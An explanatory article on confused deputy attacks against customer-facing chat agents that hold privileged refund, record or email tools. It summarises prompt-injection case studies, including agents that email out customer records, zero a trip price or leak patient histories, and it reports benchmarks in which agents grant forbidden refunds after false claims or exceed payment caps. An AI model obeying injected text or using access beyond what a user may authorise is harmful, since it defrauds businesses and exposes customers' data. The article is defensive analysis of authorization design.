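# Confused deputy attacks through customer-facing chat agents with privileged back-end tools

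## What a confused deputy is, and how a chat assistant becomes one

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its chat assistant to refund an order that somebody else placed. The assistant is a language model and cannot move money itself, but it can pass the request to a refund program that can pay out on any order in the shop's database. If the program pays, the customer has obtained money through software that was authorized to send it, without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

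Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf. In the shop, the deputy could be the front-end agent, which is the language-model assistant that talks to the customer, or the refund program, which is a back-end agent or tool. Back-end agents and tools are anything behind the assistant that can read or change orders, money or accounts. The principal is the person or organisation a component acts for, and in the refund case the program acted for the wrong one. The requester can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between two agents, where one without a permission asks one that has it. The pattern is about half a century old and, as the paper notes, not specific to AI.

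### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events had happened about eleven years earlier, and they went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run it, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
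2. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To make this possible they gave it a "home files license", a permission to write to files in its own directory.
3. Tymshare's billing file, BILL, sat in the same directory.
4. A user came to know the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
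5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found the license and opened it, and the compiler wrote debugging text over the billing information.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write anything to SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a user with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one.

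According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers granted the license. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A shop does much the same thing when it connects a refund tool to an assistant already in service.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with both the authority of the user who had started it and the authority of the license. Its programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but the system gave them no way to specify this. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program specify which of the two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail, as it should. But the fix did not generalise well, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and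 the system had other kinds of permission besides file access.

### Access-control lists, capabilities and ambient authority

The usual way to protect a file is an access-control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a list of the principals authorized to have access to an object. When a request arrives, the operating system looks up whoever is making it. At Tymshare that was the compiler, and the system correctly found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It did not check the permissions of the user who had supplied the file name.

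*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes the problem to the name of a resource and the right to use it coming from different sources. The user supplied the name, Tymshare supplied the right, and the compiler combined them. The paper calls the compiler's kind of permission ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Such permission applies to whatever a program names, and it depends on the program's identity rather than on who made the request. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way.

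A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right over it. In a capability system, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user has no token for BILL to give the compiler, and the name alone would not open the file. Hardy had feared that the tokens would fill the machine's storage, but the capability systems he and his colleagues built were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists.

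A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues point out that the danger returns when a program holds many capabilities and tries each one until something works, even though each capability is distinct. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, extends the objection to chains of services. Within a single call, a capability ties a resource's name to the right to use it, but a component loses that protection if it stores the capability and later uses it outside the request that supplied it. An assistant would have this problem if it stored thousands of customers' tokens together and used whichever one worked.

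Least privilege, a simpler-looking remedy, limits the damage a confused deputy can do but leaves the confusion in place. It means giving each component only the permissions its present task needs. Tymshare plainly violated it by giving the compiler access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. But even if the compiler could write only to the statistics file, a user could still name that file and ruin the statistics, as Hardy warned in an aside. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version of the story in which the compiler needs every permission it has, including write access to BILL to record charges, and a user can still make it overwrite that file. Similarly, a tool that can only refund orders can still refund the wrong order.

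### What a language model adds

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and emits a structured call, the host program executes the call, and the result may influence what the model does next. Because the model produces only text and ordinary software carries out actions such as moving money, Surapani and colleagues insist that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision. Something other than the model has to decide whether the principal is allowed to take the action.

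Developers steer an agent with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. It usually describes the agent's role and tools, and some developers also include access rules. *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*, by the security company Quarkslab, shows how little protection such a rule gives. Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a tool that could fetch a patient's history, then added a sentence to the system prompt limiting access to the logged-in patient. A request for another patient's record, which had worked before, now failed. An indirect prompt injection then retrieved the record anyway, because the tool did not enforce the rule.

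Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no right to instruct the model. It is direct when the person in the conversation types it, for example to override the developer's rules, and indirect when the agent reads it in a document, ticket or email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. This can work because a model receives instructions and data together as one run of text.

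Not every outside instruction is an attack. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) count an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The website's author is a stranger, but the user wants the assistant to follow the recipe's instruction about oven temperature, so that instruction is not an injection.

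In their model of an agent, the language model chooses each action based on the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and results, and stored memory, which includes the system prompt. These inputs do not include the table of who may access what. A developer can write the table's contents into the prompt, as Quarkslab did, but they then become one more piece of text for the language model to weigh against the rest.

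### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues collect permissions in a set R of pairs, where a pair (a, b) means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

A confused deputy attack occurs when a user has no right to a resource, the agent does, and the agent uses its access to carry out the user's request. In one paper's example, an employee asks an assistant for everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database but the assistant is, and it runs the query with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

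In the shop, the user is the logged-in customer and the target is the other person's order. R contains no pair that joins the two. The refund program, however, runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to software and has its own standing permissions. This account can access every order. The program pays the refund because the customer asked for it, so the condition holds.

Gallo splits the definition into four parts and applies it to Hardy's compiler. The refund fits beside it:

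| Gallo's condition | The compiler | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| The user lacks the privilege | The user may not write to BILL | The customer may not refund the other person's order |
| The deputy has the privilege | The license covers all of SYSX | The service account covers every order |
| The user sends the deputy a request | The user names BILL as the output file | The customer asks for a refund on that order |
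| The deputy acts as a consequence | The compiler overwrites BILL | The refund program pays |

Gallo's definition makes the causal link a separate condition. If a nightly batch job refunds the same order for another reason, the customer's request did not cause the refund and there is no confused deputy. For a shop, the more useful difference is that Gallo defines a privilege as an operation paired with a resource. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on their own order long after the return period has ended. The customer is allowed to view that order, so a check that only links the customer to the order would allow the refund. But the customer lacks the privilege "refund, this order", so under Gallo's definition a program that pays the refund is a confused deputy, even though the order is the customer's own.

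Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user, and leave open how permissions should pass when one agent hands a task to another. Even the refund does not fit neatly within this limit, because the assistant talks to the customer while a different component pays, and the condition has to apply to the two together.

### Three faults under one name

The term "confused deputy" can be applied very broadly. In *CWE-441*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE applies it to any product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving where the request came from, so that the product appears to be the source. According to a note in the entry, one could call the confused deputy a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker, since the vulnerable program nearly always has the permission the attacker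 wants. A label that broad is not much help to someone repairing a refund system, because at least three different faults can send the money to the wrong person, each with a different missing check.

An impostor may give the name of the customer who placed an order, and the assistant may accept it. The system then lacks authentication, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as verifying the identity of the person making a request. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) applies the term "confused-deputy logic" to the Instagram support assistant that reset passwords on the strength of a convincing chat. Gallo's wording would cover such a case because it depends only on whether the requester has the privilege, not on whether anyone has identified the requester. Siu and colleagues would exclude it because they require an authenticated user, and Hardy's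 diagnosis also suggests excluding it. A refund program could set aside its own authority and use only the customer's, as Hardy wanted, and still pay an impostor, because the request already carries the name of the customer being impersonated. Strictly, then, mistaken identity is a separate fault that occurs before the deputy's.

Alternatively, the system may identify the customer correctly but never check whether that customer is allowed to make the request. This is what happens in the refund example from the opening if the customer has logged in under their own name. It is also Hardy's case in the strict sense, and the only one of the three that plainly meets both Gallo's formal condition and the one from Siu and colleagues. The missing check is per-action authorization, which decides whether a particular call, with its actual values, is allowed for this principal. Surapani and colleagues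 separate authentication from authorization because a valid login establishes who the customer is but not whose orders they may refund. The failure doesn't require clever wording, since a customer could receive a stranger's refund by mistyping an order number.

When the attack comes through text an outsider wrote, the customer can be genuine and the request harmless. The assistant reads a ticket or an email on the customer's behalf and treats a sentence that a third party wrote there as an instruction. The literature disagrees about what to call this. *DelegateGuard* (2026) calls it the classic confused-deputy problem. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and defines the confused deputy as manipulation through injected content, which would exclude Hardy's compiler. Surapani and colleagues call it a "variant". *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes it from the traditional cases because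 the doubt is over what the principal intended, not which principal the deputy serves. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately.

Whether all four of Gallo's conditions can hold depends on who counts as the requester. They can hold if it is the person who planted the sentence, but may not if it is the customer, because the sentence might tell the assistant to cancel the customer's own order, which the customer has every right to do. A check on the customer's rights would allow that cancellation. The missing check is whether the instruction came from a legitimate source, or whether the action serves what the customer asked for.

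The distinction also limits how far David C's pessimism applies. He describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, while engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, they may never fully fix prompt injection, because the model does not separate instructions from data. His argument is about the model, but the refund program is ordinary software and can check that the logged-in customer owns the order even if someone has manipulated the assistant. He himself recommends putting deterministic safeguards outside the model and assuming that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants.

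## How authority spreads through a tiered support system

The refund in the opening example went through one assistant and one program. A larger shop may divide the work further. Its front-end agent, which has no authority to issue refunds, passes each problem to a router, a program or model that picks a specialist. The router sends refund problems to a back-end refund agent, which decides whether to pay and, if so, calls a payment program to move the money.

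The refund agent may refund what the buyer paid on any of the shop's 50,000 open orders, up to £1,000 per order. The average order is £60. An attacker has an ordinary customer account with one £40 order.

### One request, hop by hop

Suppose the attacker logs in and asks for a refund on another customer's order. If nobody designed the system to carry the customer's identity along, the request travels like this:

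| Hop | What passes on | What drops out | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to front-end agent | The customer's message, and a login session that identifies the account | Nothing yet | The customer's, for chatting and viewing their own orders |
| Front-end agent to router | A summary with the order number, and the front end's own credential | The exact message and the login session | The front end's, which cover routing but no refunds |
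| Router to refund agent | A refund task with an order number and a reason, and the router's credential | Any sign of who supplied the order number | The router's, which let it assign tasks |
| Refund agent to payment program | An order number and an amount, and the refund agent's credential | The reason and the rest of the conversation | The refund agent's, which cover every open order |

Every credential in the chain is genuine. The payment program pays after confirming that the call came from the refund agent and that the agent may refund this order. The attacker's login would have exposed the mismatch, but the front end did not pass it on. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Each hop may compress, alter or lose context, so a tool can receive a call with a valid credential but no link to what the user could authorize.

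The loss also makes any later investigation harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists shared service accounts as one reason a company can't trace an agent's action to a person. In the shop, the payment log would name the refund agent, as it does for every refund.

It isn't obvious whose permissions should apply at each step. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers letting every agent inherit the user's full authority, which breaks least privilege, because an agent that only looks up delivery dates could then do everything else the customer can do. Letting each agent act only under its own service identity may leave it with too few permissions to finish the job. The shop's refund agent has the opposite problem, because its service account has permission to issue refunds on every customer's order.

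Part of the loss comes from agents passing requests to each other in free prose. *Risks and Controls* recommends structured handoffs, in which the sender fills in fixed fields. In its example, a company chatbot sends a travel request as a sentence, and the booking agent guesses the wrong departure airport and a business-class fare. If the chatbot sends a form instead, the booking agent sees that the airport and fare class fields are empty and has the chatbot ask the traveller.

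A form keeps only the information it has fields for. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built small simulated companies staffed by language-model agents to study what went wrong between them. In one, a finance manager liked the idea of a discount, but nobody had approved it. The customer database offered four status values, and none of them could express that. The decision first went wrong in the status field in 41 of 150 runs, more often than anywhere else, and 38 of the final emails misinformed the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. A refund form with fields for an order number and an amount, but not for the logged-in account, would lose the customer's identity every time.

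### Layers of principals and a lost read-only limit

Surapani and colleagues sort the parties to a tool call into five layers. They call all of them principals, even the software.

- Layer 0 is the human user, here the customer. Legitimate authority for the task starts with them.
- Layer 1 is the operator, here the shop, which chooses the models and tools, sets policy and issues credentials.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the main model that interprets the task and picks tools or helpers. The front-end agent and the router share this job.
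- Layer 3 holds the sub-agents, such as the refund agent.
- Layer 4 holds the tool endpoints, such as the payment program, the order database or an email inbox.

Both top layers set limits. A customer might ask for something shop policy forbids, and the shop might install a tool that a particular customer has no right to use.

The layers put authority in order, but text can travel in any direction. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of a system, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. An inbox appears on both. An agent needs permission to read it, and strangers write what the agent reads there. Their worked example shows how the two maps can come apart:

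1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent and leaves out the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service behind the tool can authenticate the caller. It cannot tell that text from Layer 4 led the orchestrator in Layer 2 beyond what the user in Layer 0 had delegated.

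This example is hypothetical. The read-only limit was only implied by the word "summarize". Nobody had written it as a rule that a machine could check, so the orchestrator had no rule to attach to the handoff and the payment tool had none to check the call against. The user's request and every login were legitimate.

Ma and colleagues measured how often this kind of loss does harm. In another of their simulated companies, an employee's assistant could search only a public directory. For anything else, it had to ask a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which could read a colleague's full record. The employee asked an ordinary planning question and never requested private data, but received restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. All ten models leaked, at rates from 11% to 100%. The specialist had a tool for checking who the employee was and which fields they were entitled to see,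 but did not use it in any of the 90 runs.

Ma and colleagues chose a vulnerable configuration in which the handoff carried no identity, the records had no field-by-field restrictions, and the specialist's instructions favoured complete answers, so the 78% figure is not an estimate for deployed systems. When they changed the workflow to include the employee's authenticated permissions in the handoff, no restricted data got through in 20 runs, and all 20 still produced an answer to the question. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the retest used a single model, and the model that leaked least in the original runs did so only 11% of the time.

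### Reachable authority

A list of the front-end agent's permissions would show no refund rights, and someone reviewing the system might conclude that the agent was harmless. But the front end can set the refund agent in motion. Reachable authority is a component's own permissions plus those of every component it can set in motion, directly or through others:

reach(front end) = own(front end) ∪ own(router) ∪ own(refund agent)

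The union (∪) counts an order once even if the front end can reach it by two routes. Neither the front end nor the router can issue refunds directly, but the refund agent can refund 50,000 orders averaging £60 each. The front end therefore has no direct authority but £3 million of reachable authority. The attacker is entitled to a refund of at most £40.

The formula omits the payment program because it adds nothing here. The program may also be able to pay suppliers, but the refund agent can use it only for refunds. The calculation also assumes that ordinary code blocks any refund larger than the order's cost. Without that check, the only limit would be £1,000 per order, and the front end's reach would be £50 million. Both figures are upper limits on the refunds the front end can cause, not forecasts of what an attacker would gain. If a shop refunds only the card that paid, the attacker wouldn't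 get the money, but the shop could still lose it.

Others have defined similar measures. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, describes approaches that graph permissions and count every resource a party can reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's direct "blast radius" from its effective one, defining each as the greatest distance between any two actions in the relevant set. In one worked example, the effective radius is four times the direct one. These measures leave out how much money is at stake, which a shop would want to know first.

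It is normal for a customer or an assistant to cause something it could not do itself. Gallo distinguishes the authority to cause an action from the authority to perform it. Someone who pays through a payment gateway has no access to the bank's systems but is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway is a legitimate delegate. Likewise, if the return policy allowed it, the attacker could ask for the £40 back through the front end, and this would not be a confused deputy attack. The front end needs some reach to be useful. The fault is that it can reach the same £3 million whichever customer is talking.

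Whether the front end can cause all £3 million of refunds depends on how the refund agent handles requests. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose that a group of components has the authority to cause an action if it can do so without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. The front end may therefore propose and even approve a refund without having the authority to cause it, because the refund agent can refuse. But Wu and colleagues add that a second component provides no separation if the first can change the second's rules, disable it, bypass it or create all the inputs it accepts.

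In the shop as described, the front end creates the refund agent's inputs. The refund agent's only information about the customer comes from the summary, so anyone who can steer the summary can supply whatever facts the refund agent requires. For this purpose, the two agents are one component, even if they run on different machines with different credentials.

### When the assistant holds the tools itself

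The simplest layout has no tiers. One assistant reads the customer's message and calls the tools itself, so its direct and reachable authority are the same. The best-documented cases use this layout.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without code. Microsoft had shown the original in a promotional video in October 2024. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built the replica. It started work whenever anyone emailed a support inbox. It had a file listing which staff member handled each account, a tool that read customer records stored in Salesforce, and a tool that sent email. Its job was to forward each request to the right colleague with some background on the customer.

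Researchers at Zenity Labs wrote to the inbox as outsiders. Their first emails got the agent to reply with the names of its data sources and tools. They then asked for the contents, and the agent emailed back the whole staff file, about ten rows, followed by dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted in one message. No employee had to click or approve anything. According to Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the demonstration used a replica in a Salesforce test environment, so no real customers' records leaked.

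At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat observed that such agents often filter their inputs and outputs. "But there's no filter between the LLM and its tools," he said, as SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports. At least two checks were missing there: whether the records belonged to the sender's account, and whether the outgoing email was addressed to a colleague, even though the agent's whole purpose was to forward requests to colleagues. Zenity advised restricting which addresses can trigger the agent. That would suit an internal mailbox, but a support inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

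Zenity reported the problem in February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix in April, rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised the malicious emails, and Zenity warned that other wordings would get through. A classifier may reduce successful attacks, but it doesn't change what the agent can access, so the next wording that works would expose the same customer database. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's July report sobering, though it admitted to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

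The number of vulnerable agents may be overstated. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about the research, says the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell relays a warning from Zenity that over 3,500 agents remain "wide open" to similar attacks. Finding an agent doesn't establish which tools it has or whether an injection would work on it.

Zenity's agent could only read customer data and send it out. Tenable's demonstration travel agent (2025), also made in Copilot Studio, had permission to edit records, and an injected instruction got it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The permission to update a booking also covered the price field, and the tool did not check which field the agent was changing.

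Quarkslab's medical assistant was also a laboratory demonstration, with an invented clinic and a small database. It gave a logged-in patient another patient's history on request because its tool accepted any patient number the model supplied, without checking it against the login. Quarkslab then fixed the tool without changing the model, and restored the original system prompt, which had no access rule. The tool now compared the supplied number with the logged-in patient's, and the indirect injection that had worked before failed. Quarkslab also suggested a shorter version in which the tool reads the patient number from the login session, so the model doesn't choose it. The company reported individual attempts on one older model and no success rates, but the fix doesn't depend on how often the model supplies the wrong number.

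This repair works only if the tool has access to the login. In Quarkslab's application, the chat and the tool shared a session. The shop's refund agent is two hops behind the login, so the same repair would not work there until someone changed the system to pass the customer's identity to the agent.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports a month of authorized attacks on two production assistants that employees used through the messaging service Slack. One, Saturday, handled IT and security questions, and the other, DevBot, helped software developers. Such agents connect to email, code repositories and meeting software. Beede got the two assistants to act with the permissions of over-privileged service accounts when they should have used those of the person asking, which is almost the same problem Hardy described.

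In a thread with several people, an assistant also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data because it did not check whether everyone in the thread had a right to see the answer. Access to the code-hosting service GitHub continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. Prompt injection exposed part of a service account's credentials. Beede also tricked an agent into posting a complete phishing message to a channel that all staff read, which exploited the company's trust in the assistant as well as the assistant's right to post.

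These agents served employees, not customers, and Beede's short abstract gives no attempt counts or success rates. It does show that over-privileged service accounts occur in working systems as well as in laboratories. The Zenity, Tenable and Quarkslab results show only that the attacks work on systems the testers built, though Zenity modelled its copy closely on a real one.

### When the assistant calls specialists

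Suppose the shop moved the refund tool from its only assistant to a new refund agent. The assistant's direct authority would fall from £3 million to zero. Its reachable authority would still be £3 million, unless the refund agent checked something the assistant couldn't fake.

Companies have other reasons to divide the work. *DelegateGuard* credits delegation with modularity, specialization, and lower delay and cost. *Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a product-research system in which a central orchestrator calls specialist agents as if they were tools, and a review agent checks the result at the end. In its developers' tests, this version broke its instructions significantly less often than one that ran the agents in a fixed order without an orchestrator. Those tests measured quality in ordinary use, with nobody trying to mislead the agents.

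In the same system, the specialists are separate agents, but each writes its output to a shared store that later specialists read. If a customer's message shapes one agent's output, it can also affect the next agent, whatever credentials the two hold.

When a company splits support work among several agents, each agent's spending limit covers only its own payments. Ma and colleagues simulated a company in which five service agents, from support to billing, could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval. The employee handbook capped compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but no code enforced the cap. A simulated customer approached one agent after another without mentioning earlier payments. The agents' combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment was within the individual limit.

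Missing information doesn't fully explain this. In one run, the customer had already received $40 when the billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw the new total of $50 and paid $15 more. Each agent had authority over its own payment, but none was in charge of the total. After the researchers repaired the workflow, the cap held in all 20 test runs.

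### When agents find one another

In the most flexible layout, agents advertise what they can do and an orchestrator chooses among them during the conversation, so the assistant has no fixed links to particular specialists. *EREBOTS 4.0* (2026), a framework for building conversational assistants, works this way. The orchestrator fetches a "card" with each agent's name, description, skills and address, then selects one specialist, several or none. Agents on ServiceNow's business platform can also discover one another.

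As a result, reachable authority changes over time. If the shop registers a new agent that issues gift cards, the front end's reach grows that day even though nobody has changed it, and last month's review of it may already be wrong. Surapani and colleagues call the general problem tool-set drift. An agent approved for reading a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without a new release of its code, and they recommend a new approval whenever the set of tools changes.

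Selecting agents by description has another weakness, because the agents write the descriptions themselves. Ma and colleagues had an orchestrator choose one of three reviewers for a contract based on their self-reported abilities. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed for the decisive check, but the orchestrator chose a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs. All the agents were honest and belonged to the same company, so the test measured poor judgment about competence rather than an attack. For a refund, the missing safeguard would be an independent record of which agents may handle money.

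A tiered system also makes it harder to find out afterwards what happened. According to *EREBOTS 4.0*, nobody can reconstruct a turn that crosses the orchestrator, a specialist and a tool server from the records of any one of them. The framework therefore gives each step an identifier and records which earlier step caused it. This lets an investigator connect the steps, but it doesn't prevent a wrong refund.

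### Separation of duties against lost context

The security argument for tiers is separation of duties, which means dividing a risky action so that no single person or component can complete it alone. A bank might have one clerk enter a large transfer and another release it. In the shop, the model that reads strangers' messages holds no payment credential. An attacker who extracts everything the front end holds still can't call the payment program directly, and the shop has an added point at which it can refuse a request. A single assistant with its own refund tool offers neither advantage.

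Later stages sometimes catch earlier mistakes. In the discount experiment, wrong information appeared at some handoff in 96 runs, and in 60 of them the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer. The agent at the end of that chain could hold the email back or edit it before sending. In the experiment with employee records, the specialist disclosed restricted data 73 times and the assistant passed it on 70 times. The assistant had no information about what the employee was entitled to see, so it could do little except relay the answer.

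The second clerk at the bank is useful because they can check the account themselves. A refund agent that works from the front end's summary adds no independent check, like a clerk who sees only the first clerk's note. The handoff may even have made matters worse by removing the login that a single assistant would still have had. If the refund agent receives the customer's identity from the login system and looks up the order's owner in the shop's records, it can refuse a stranger's order however persuasive the summary is. The attacker could then obtain at most £40 through the front end.

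## Why an agreeable assistant passes the request on

The shop could also try to stop the stranger's refund earlier by telling the front-end agent in its system prompt never to forward such a request. Language models break instructions of this kind often enough that researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to count the failures. The experiments suggest that eagerness to please, the obvious explanation, accounts for less of the problem than it seems to.

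### What pulls against refusal

Developers train chat models partly by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful, and few people rate a refusal that way. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows the effect in a small shop that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in its San Francisco office. The model set prices and dealt over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. They talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and several free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing codes, but resumed within days.

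The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it rarely refused a request that merely cost the shop money. No rule forbade discounts, and the system didn't check prices against a minimum. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and also blames thin instructions and poor tools.

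Anthropic then ran a second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) with newer models, better tools and a second agent as the shopkeeper's manager. After Anthropic added the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks that is why they shared so many blind spots.

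Anthropic got better results by prompting the agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The quotes became higher, slower and more realistic. A company that judges its assistant on how fast it closes cases discourages such checks, because a lookup takes time and granting the request ends the conversation. Benchmark scores can add to the pressure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as failing if it hands the customer to a person when company policy would have let it settle the matter. This is reasonable, since an agent that refuses everything is useless, but a developer who tunes an assistant to such a score can't simply tell it to refuse whenever it is in doubt.

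The agent's rules are usually written in prose, like the customer's requests, and *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents tend to treat the two as equally important. Human staff also use their own judgment where a written policy has gaps. According to Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, companies never wrote much of their authorization as software, and relied on the discretion of whoever handled the request. A clerk might pause at an odd request that no rule mentions, but a company can't count on a model with the same policy to do so.

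### Four reasons for one wrong refund

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund after 60. The assistant might agree for any of these reasons:

| Reason | What happens | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to persuasion | The assistant has the rule and the dates right, but grants the refund because the customer pleads or threatens | Code that compares the dates |
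| Misreading a rule | The assistant counts the 30 days from the wrong date, with no pressure from anyone | Code that compares the dates |
| Believing a false claim | The customer says a manager extended the deadline, and the assistant treats this as fact | A lookup of the extension in the shop's records |
| Following text framed as part of the task | A document attached to the case presents the refund as a step needed to close it | Whether the document's author may order refunds |

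Of these reasons, only yielding to persuasion is strictly agreeableness. An assistant that nobody could charm or bully might still make the payment for any of the others.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, came closest to measuring these causes separately. They had a language model draft 130 requests, including refunds and insurance claims, that written criteria clearly rule out because the company's records lack one required item, such as a receipt. A second model, acting as the reviewer, received the criteria, a fact sheet marked as verified, and a note from the customer marked as unverified. Only the note changed between versions. In one, the customer chatted about filling in the form. In the others, the customer argued from the known facts, made an emotional appeal, insulted the reviewer, or claimed to have the missing item.

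In this test, credulity caused far more wrong approvals than agreeableness did. The invented fact raised the rate of wrong approvals by up to 28.2 percentage points, while argument, emotion and insults raised it by at most 3.1 points in any of nine combinations of model and setting, and sometimes lowered it. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, approved 14.4% of the requests when given only the harmless note, which reflects only a failure to apply the rule.

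False statements also worked more often after a denial than in a new request. In one case Claude Haiku 5.5 denied an insurance claim for a broken stand mixer because the file held no proof of ownership. The customer replied that the receipt was attached, and the model approved the claim even though nothing was attached. When Yao and colleagues put the same words in the note on a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied it and called the receipt unverified. In all seven settings of the smaller models tested this way, a false statement led to approval 14 to 49 percentage points more often after a denial than in a new request. Polite persistence or an emotional appeal after a denial succeeded at most 1.9% of the time.

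Yao and colleagues also compared a claim sent after a scripted reply of "Noted." with the same claim merged into the original request. The separate message did better in six of the seven settings, by as much as 43 points, so the denial itself wasn't the cause. However, only four of those gaps reappeared in a replication. The models may have treated the later message as newer than the records. When a line in the prompt stated that someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged, a significant gap remained in only one setting. But the line also reduced approvals of fresh requests, so that explanation is incomplete.

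Models differ widely in how they treat false claims of authority. With reasoning on, Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of the ineligible requests when they came with a forged supervisor's approval, against 9.5% with the harmless note. With reasoning off, it approved only 3.6% with the forged approval, and none of the other models became significantly more likely to approve. An unsupported claim also worked in Anthropic's shop during a vote on a name for the manager agent. One employee said that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeping agent, which had not been given a way to count the votes, accepted this and, after some further confusion, announced that the colleague was now chief executive.

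### Customers who keep talking

Yao and colleagues tested a reviewer that answers a few messages and has no tools. Nakash and colleagues, at IBM, tested agents that hold a conversation and can change bookings. They started from an existing set of customer-service tasks, picked out 20 airline requests that the airline's policy forbids, and had a language model play the customer four times for each. Their own attacker, called CRAFT, had read the airline's policy. It planned its story around false premises, such as insurance that the customer had never bought. These are the results when both the customer and the agent were GPT-4o:

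| Customer's approach | Success in a single try | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 42.5% | 60% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65% |
| Emotional appeals | 50% | 65% |
| False premises fitted to the policy | 70% | 85% |

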